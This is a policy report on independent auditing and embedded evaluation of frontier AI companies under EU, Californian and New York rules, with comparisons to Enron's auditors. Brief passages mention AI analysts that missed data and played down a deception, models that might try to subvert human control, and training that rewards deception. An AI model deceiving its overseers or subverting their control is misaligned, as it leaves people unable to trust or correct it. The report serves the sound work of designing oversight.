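The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These companies must evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but the Act does not explicitly require them to use outside evaluators. The expectation that they will do so comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

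A company that signs the chapter agrees to assess a model fully before putting it on the EU market, and again in some circumstances afterwards. It must consider at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of people on a large scale.

The company tests the model for these risks itself and must also appoint qualified, independent evaluators to test it. An early draft mentioned the EU's AI Office as a possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, but in the final version the company finds the evaluators.

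The Code is fairly specific about what evaluators should get, but it qualifies most of its requirements with words like "adequate" and "appropriate".

| What the company provides | What the Code mentions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Activations, gradients (which show how small changes inside a model would affect its output), raw output scores, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | Which of these a particular test needs, and how much weight to give to security |
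| Information | Model specifications, relevant training data, test questions and earlier results | How much detail is appropriate for each risk and method |
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days suitable for most of them | When a shorter period is enough |
| Resources | Computing power, staff and engineering support | How much of each |

Charnock and colleagues object that the Code does not explain what appropriate access means in practice. The company therefore makes the first judgement about how much its evaluator can see, and it has an interest in the answer. Evaluators can still cite the Code in negotiations. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, far fewer than the Code's 20 business days. That does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are an example and some tests need less time, but OpenAI would need a reason for allowing so little.

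The Code also bars companies from storing or analysing an evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission, which helps keep the questions out of later training.

### Two exceptions to outside evaluation

A company can skip the outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The new model must not score higher on relevant tests than the earlier model, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also have no reason to expect new dangers. This exception lets companies avoid repeating a full evaluation for every minor update, but it should not cover a model with much greater abilities.

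However, the exception could excuse a new model from outside testing even if no outsider ever tested the older model used as the safe comparison. This can happen when the older model was on the market before the Code appeared. The company must have detailed knowledge of the older model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but the company makes this judgement itself.

A company is also excused if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find qualified evaluators. It may then release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The rule is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to offer terms that would attract more of them. For example, if an evaluator turned down a job because of restrictive confidentiality rules, the company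 could count this towards a failed search.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It acts through the AI Office and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027 (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

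These powers could give outside testing in Europe much of what METR lacked, since a company cannot refuse a lawful demand from the AI Office just because it dislikes the questions. But the Code is only one way to comply with the Act, which the Office enforces. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025. A company that does not sign can try to show that its own tests are good enough, and the Office would then have to decide whether they are.

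That takes expert staff. When the Code appeared, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the wider team implementing the Act to 200. They admired Britain's AISI for recruiting specialists from the leading companies with unusually high government pay, and warned that the EU would otherwise lose such people to bodies like AISI. The FAA's difficulty in judging Boeing's safety assessments supports their concern.

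### How the EU checks high-risk AI systems

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their use instead of their general abilities. These systems include software that screens job applicants, grades students or decides who gets credit, and AI that controls a safety function in a product. Before selling such a system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human supervision. The maker often does this check itself.

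| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | The maker |
| Biometric systems, such as some kinds of face recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied approved European standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever those laws require, which for riskier products is usually a notified body |

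The maker of a hiring tool can approve it for sale in the EU without an outside check, while an employer in New York City may need an independent audit to use the same tool. The city's law is not stricter overall, because the EU's requirements cover far more than selection rates and authorities can demand the maker's records later. When the EU does require an outside check by a notified body, the maker usually chooses and pays that body, as with medical implants.

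Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have a separate timetable, so the delay did not affect the AI Office's new powers.

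### Disclosure laws in California and New York State

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. The law that followed in 2025, SB 53, relies on disclosure instead. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing it.

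A company could comply by reporting that no outsiders took part. It can also redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, though it must explain the redactions as far as it can. The law sets no minimum for an evaluator's access or time. But a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for false statements about these risks, so its claims about outside testing should be more reliable than those in an ordinary press release.

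SB 53 also partly avoids the problem of null compliance. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Outsiders can roughly estimate both figures, and a company can't escape the rules by redescribing how its managers make decisions.

The governor of New York State signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows California's approach. A developer may be able to use much of the same paperwork in several places. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, and includes a section on independent external assessors.

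Interest in compulsory AI audits has returned. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want them, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

At the federal level, the White House has a voluntary framework. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026. These evaluators would not need a company's invitation to return, so they could press it harder than METR could. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

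### The case for requiring audits

When testing is voluntary, the companies that agree to it may be the ones with the least to hide, and they bear costs that their rivals avoid. A legal requirement would apply to every company and let evaluators speak more frankly.

Requiring an audit does not by itself make the audit honest. The law had required Gujarat's plants to hire auditors since 1996, and those auditors still reported most of the dirty plants as clean. New York City's law and the EU Code both require or expect an outside check but let the company choose who does it, the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Evaluators would be less dependent on the companies if a public body assigned them, or at least had their work rechecked.

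### Objections to a mandate

The cost of audits is hardest on small companies. New York City reduces it by letting employers share an audit, and small developers that sign the EU Code can ask the AI Office for help. For the largest AI developers, delay is probably a bigger problem than fees, because they compete to release models first and 20 business days is four weeks. A rule that applied to all the leading developers would reduce this disadvantage, but not for a company with rivals the law doesn't cover.

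The cost could also fall on companies that lawmakers don't have in mind. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years unless the Commission updated it. Requiring full outside evaluations of hundreds of models, most of them well behind the frontier, would be hard to justify.

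A more serious objection is that the methods are immature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a lack of stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and notes that some emerging safety practices conflict with established ones. If a legislature wrote today's tests into law, companies could end up optimising for measures that soon become meaningless. This can happen even with a simple, long-established measure like the impact ratio, since an employer can publish a reassuring number that excludes everyone who left a demographic question blank.

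This is a good argument against a fixed pass mark, but a weaker one against requiring access. Investigators learned a great deal from OpenAI's transcripts without an agreed test of whether an AI model is safe. A law could require companies to admit qualified evaluators, answer their questions and let them publish, and leave the choice of methods to people who can update it. The drawback is that the law would then depend heavily on terms such as "appropriate", which companies will interpret in their own favour unless a regulator objects.

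There may also be too few competent evaluators. The EU had this problem when it tightened its rules on medical devices and had too few notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices, to apply them. Supporters of mandates reply that steady demand would attract people to the field, and New York City's Local Law 144 did create a market for auditing hiring software. But such a market can also attract firms that do cheap, superficial work, and the city does not check auditors' qualifications before they start. Lawmakers could begin by requiring audits only of the few developers whose models pose the greatest risk, then extend the requirement as more qualified evaluators become available.

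## Proposed standards for the access and independence of AI auditors

The EU Code largely lets AI companies decide what counts as "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. In 2026, researchers, evaluators and two leading AI companies proposed more specific terms. Most of the later proposals concern embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its senior staff.

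### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The scale runs from a time-limited audit of a single system to continuous checks that could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
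| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if that information is right | The best current practice, recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Evidence from across the company's systems and procedures, with few assumptions left unchecked | The same, with much less need to trust the company | Not yet feasible |
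| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deception | The company has not misled the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

An auditor moves up this scale by taking less on trust. TÜV Rheinland, for example, could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its production, or gone further and checked those purchases with the gel supplier.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report would probably rank near the bottom of the scale, because METR could verify few of the company's answers. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 were closer to AAL-2. At AAL-4, an auditor would have to know that the company had disclosed every important model and that nobody had altered the logs. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not be sure about the logs even with OpenAI's help.

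Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and early trials of the two higher levels. One of their ideas is to have an AI system summarise material too sensitive for the auditor to read. This could widen access, but the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation missed data and played down a deception, so an auditor would need a way to check the summaries.

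They also propose that every audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions lapse when those conditions change. A new model or a change in the surrounding software can make an audit misleading within days. They would therefore have auditors occasionally review slow-changing matters such as safety culture in depth, and do extra reviews after a release or serious incident, with automated monitoring in between.

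To protect independence, the paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe waiting periods when they move to or from an AI company. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could carry out these audits. These organisations would gain from more demand for audits, though the rules would also restrict them.

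### AEF-1 and the Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. An evaluator can use it to negotiate with a company and, afterwards, to report the conditions it worked under. METR, SecureBio and the non-profit research lab Transluce were early adopters.

Readers still need to check the terms of each evaluation, even with AEF-1. The Forum counts METR's four-company report as an early use of the standard, but a company could withdraw from that exercise without the public finding out.

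On 18 September 2026, the Forum published an open letter on embedded evaluators. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. **Independence.** AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator controls the text of its reports.

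2. **Several viewpoints.** A company should admit more than one organisation, and let evaluators report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.

3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

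4. **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator that reaches an unflattering conclusion should not have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding.

5. **Access.** Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Customers' data can be an exception.

A rule that gives evaluators the same access as the company's own risk staff is easier to enforce than a duty to provide "appropriate" access, because evaluators can compare what they can open with what those employees can. The rule would not help if the risk staff also lacked important facts, as the 737 MAX's chief engineer did.

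The letter is less specific about funding. It calls for money that would continue after an unfavorable report but does not say who should provide it. One option is a central fund like the one in the Gujarat experiment.

### What company leaders promised

The Forum was responding to a series of promises. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this arrangement whether or not other companies followed.

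On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The Hugging Face incident showed why access during development matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier. There was also some evidence that embedding works. In March 2026, a METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring systems found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

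Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation on the day the Forum's letter appeared. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody had settled how to fund them.

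Accenture does not fit the Forum's first condition well. It earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it and Anthropic formed a joint business group to bring Claude to its clients. This gives Accenture a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe, though it may know more than a small non-profit about how companies use AI.

### A design for embedded assessments

OpenAI published its priorities and principles on 22 September. They are based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. A safety case consists of specific claims that can be tested against evidence, and it must include its assumptions and the remaining risk.

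Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wanted outsiders to assess safety cases at every stage from training to release. Assessors would check whether the evidence was good enough, whether staff had followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. OpenAI also wanted its safeguards tested with "grey box" access, which is between black-box and white-box. Companies would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could request redactions.

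*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the same month, comes mainly from researchers at GovAI, a policy research organisation. It would start with three subjects that outsiders can hardly study from a distance: how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what it lets them do, and whether its models are aligned. An assessment would then work as follows:

1. The company and evaluator agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection.

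2. The evaluator gets whatever comparable employees get. It also gets anything else it asks for, unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse.

3. The evaluator works there continuously, and investigates further after a serious incident or major change.

4. At least every three months, it publishes a detailed report that includes earlier recommendations the company has not dealt with. The company can redact sensitive information but not criticism.

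5. A named senior employee answers for the company's response. The company publishes a plan for the recommendations it accepts and reports on its progress.

6. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to government if nothing else works.

The fifth step would fill the gap that the Belfer researchers found. The design would not force a company to act on a finding, but the public could see whether the company had refused to act or had fixed the problem without announcing it.

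### What Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

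OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. The table compares two of these pilots with the GovAI design and Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

| | GovAI paper | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
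| Subject | Monitoring, agents' permissions and alignment, with more to follow | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | The same as comparable employees | Roughly the same as the company's risk team | Selected models, data, systems and staff | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts |
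| Redaction | Narrow, and never because a finding is unfavourable | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR's work at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

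Goodfire's role is different, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well be useful, but it gives the public only weak evidence of safety, because an outsider who helps build a product is no longer well placed to judge it.

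### Disagreements over scope

Several safety researchers think OpenAI's pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

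OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce can also request more access and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

A narrow scope makes sense for a small team with six weeks, which would learn little by trying to examine a whole company. But evidence about models is different from evidence about the people in charge of them. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after an alert, and the Hugging Face investigators had no mandate to ask why. An outsider trying to understand such a decision would need to read what employees wrote to one another at the time, which these pilots still do not allow.

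OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary for people who will handle a company's secrets, but a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic. It would help if evaluators published how many of their staff a company had rejected.

### Disagreements over redaction

Everyone involved accepts that companies can redact something. They differ over how much, and over what the evaluator can tell readers about it.

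Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in set categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In theory these terms are close to what the Forum asked for, but a few categories can cover a lot of material. Anthropic made extensive redactions to METR's November report, although METR had begun that work before Anthropic announced the new terms.

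Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI restrict more, because it covers "other non-public information", and nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. It also bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most damaging restriction in these pilots, because access to internal models is a main reason to embed an evaluator.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and Transluce can bring disputes over redactions to the committee. The committee can act on findings that the public never sees. But it is part of the organisation being assessed, and outsiders will not know what it was told.

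Another restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and honest mistakes, and it is easier to hold a company to a formal statement than to a casual remark. But employees who want to report a problem may keep quiet if they expect their employer to review what they said. Apollo also has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Boeing's delegated employees kept their doubts about MCAS from the FAA even without such a rule.

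### Disagreements over time to fix problems

OpenAI wants companies to have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. The Forum's letter allows only a limited period for redaction and does not mention time for fixes.

OpenAI's position follows normal practice in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw often give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. The delay protects the public when criminals could use the flaw, such as a way around a model's safeguards. That reason applies much less to a finding that a company ignored its own alerts or that its training rewarded deception, because publishing it would not help an attacker and a delay would mainly help the company.

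A 90-day repair period would also fit badly with quarterly reports, because it would delay each finding until about the next report. If readers hear about flaws only after the company has fixed them, they cannot tell how often it uses or sells something unsafe. An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by promptly reporting that it had found a serious flaw and holding back only the technical details.

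### What happened at Arthur Andersen

Brundage and colleagues use financial auditing as one model for AI auditing. Outside accountants routinely see a company's most sensitive records and publish an opinion that investors rely on. The company chooses and pays the accountants, an arrangement that failed badly in 2001.

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had audited the energy company Enron since the 1980s. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's building, and Enron's chief accounting officer had once worked for Andersen. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, Andersen took one of its experts off Enron work after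 he had objected to the company's accounting and Enron had complained.

Enron had used a network of partnerships to hide its debts, and it went bankrupt that December. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Andersen, Enron's auditor, had almost every kind of access to the company that AI evaluators now ask for, and at least one of its experts had recognised that something was wrong. It had a good chance of finding the flaws in Enron's accounts but little reason to report them.

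### The 2002 reform and the inspection of auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Several of its rules resemble what people now propose for AI.

| American rule for financial auditors | Similar proposal for AI evaluators |
|---|---|
| An auditor cannot sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits | The Forum would bar other significant business with the company |
| Independent directors hire the auditor, instead of the executives | The Forum wants evaluators to have direct contact with the board |
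| Senior members of an audit team must wait a year before they take a top financial job at the client | Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions |
| A public board inspects audit firms and can bar them from the work | Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation |

Before the reform, the large audit firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review at about the time Enron failed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the reform created, now inspects the biggest firms every year. A levy on public companies and brokers pays for it, so it does not depend on the firms it inspects.

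The board still finds many poor audits. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That share fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest American firms. These figures overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors choose risky ones. A company's accounts can also be accurate even if its auditor gathered too little evidence.

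They also do not show whether audits have improved since Enron, because nobody inspected audits in the same way before 2002. A comparison between countries offers some evidence, because some foreign governments would not let the American board inspect auditors on their territory. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than those it could not inspect. The countries differ in other ways, but the result agrees with the evidence from Gujarat on rechecking auditors' work.

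Auditors can also try to find out in advance which of their audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff used help from former board employees to obtain the board's confidential lists of audits to be inspected, and improved some of the files before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

This record supports inspecting auditors and gives little reason to think that independence rules are enough without inspection. But financial auditing has detailed, long-established rules about what correct accounts look like, and an inspector of AI evaluators would have much less to measure their work against.

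### Objections to embedded evaluators

One objection is that people who share an office with a company's staff will come to see things as the company does. Amodei's precedent for embedding is banking, where some supervisors work full-time at the largest banks. But after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its work, and he reported in 2009 that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Gyges argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic, partly because it works in a research centre that also hosts AI companies' staff, and that any authority Anthropic can revoke is not real authority.

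Evaluators can reduce the danger by rotating staff, and a company can reduce it by admitting several organisations that publish their disagreements. The study of factory audits suggests that rotation helps a little, but new staff have to learn a complicated company from the beginning. Neither measure answers Gyges's point about authority, which only a law or a binding contract could settle.

Another objection is in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator with full access can still use a bad test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made a similar point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), saying that expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

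Apollo Research's approach, set out in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is to start from the developer's claims and try to prove them wrong. At OpenAI it will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. As in a drug trial, stating the claims first makes a bad result harder to explain away. Some of these claims are harder to test than others. A single transcript could refute the claim about internal use, but no sample could fully confirm it.

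Critics also fear that audits will lend companies credibility they have not earned. Investors trusted Enron's accounts partly because Andersen had signed them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Gyges thinks presenting METR as a check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

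A common proposal is that evaluators should publish the limits on their own work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to do this an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, and Transluce disclosed its restrictions before it started work. Putting an assurance level on the front of each report would also help. These disclosures protect careful readers, but many people will hear only that outsiders examined the company. The risk of misleading them is greatest when a company uses a narrow pilot to show that it has kept a broad promise. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz still welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to admit outside evaluators.

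The shortage of qualified people is a harder objection to answer. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo's team at OpenAI has six members. Demand for auditors may soon grow, because Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Strict rules on independence would shrink the supply further, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

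Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations pool their experts, and that an accreditation scheme certify auditors for particular subjects so that no auditor has to cover them all. Anthropic and Accenture's money could pay to train more people, though it would tie some of them to Anthropic from the start. A shortage of auditors also makes them harder to discipline. After Andersen's collapse only four large accounting firms remained, and regulators have had reason to hesitate before putting another out of business. A body that supervised AI evaluators would face the same difficulty if only two or three evaluators could do the work.
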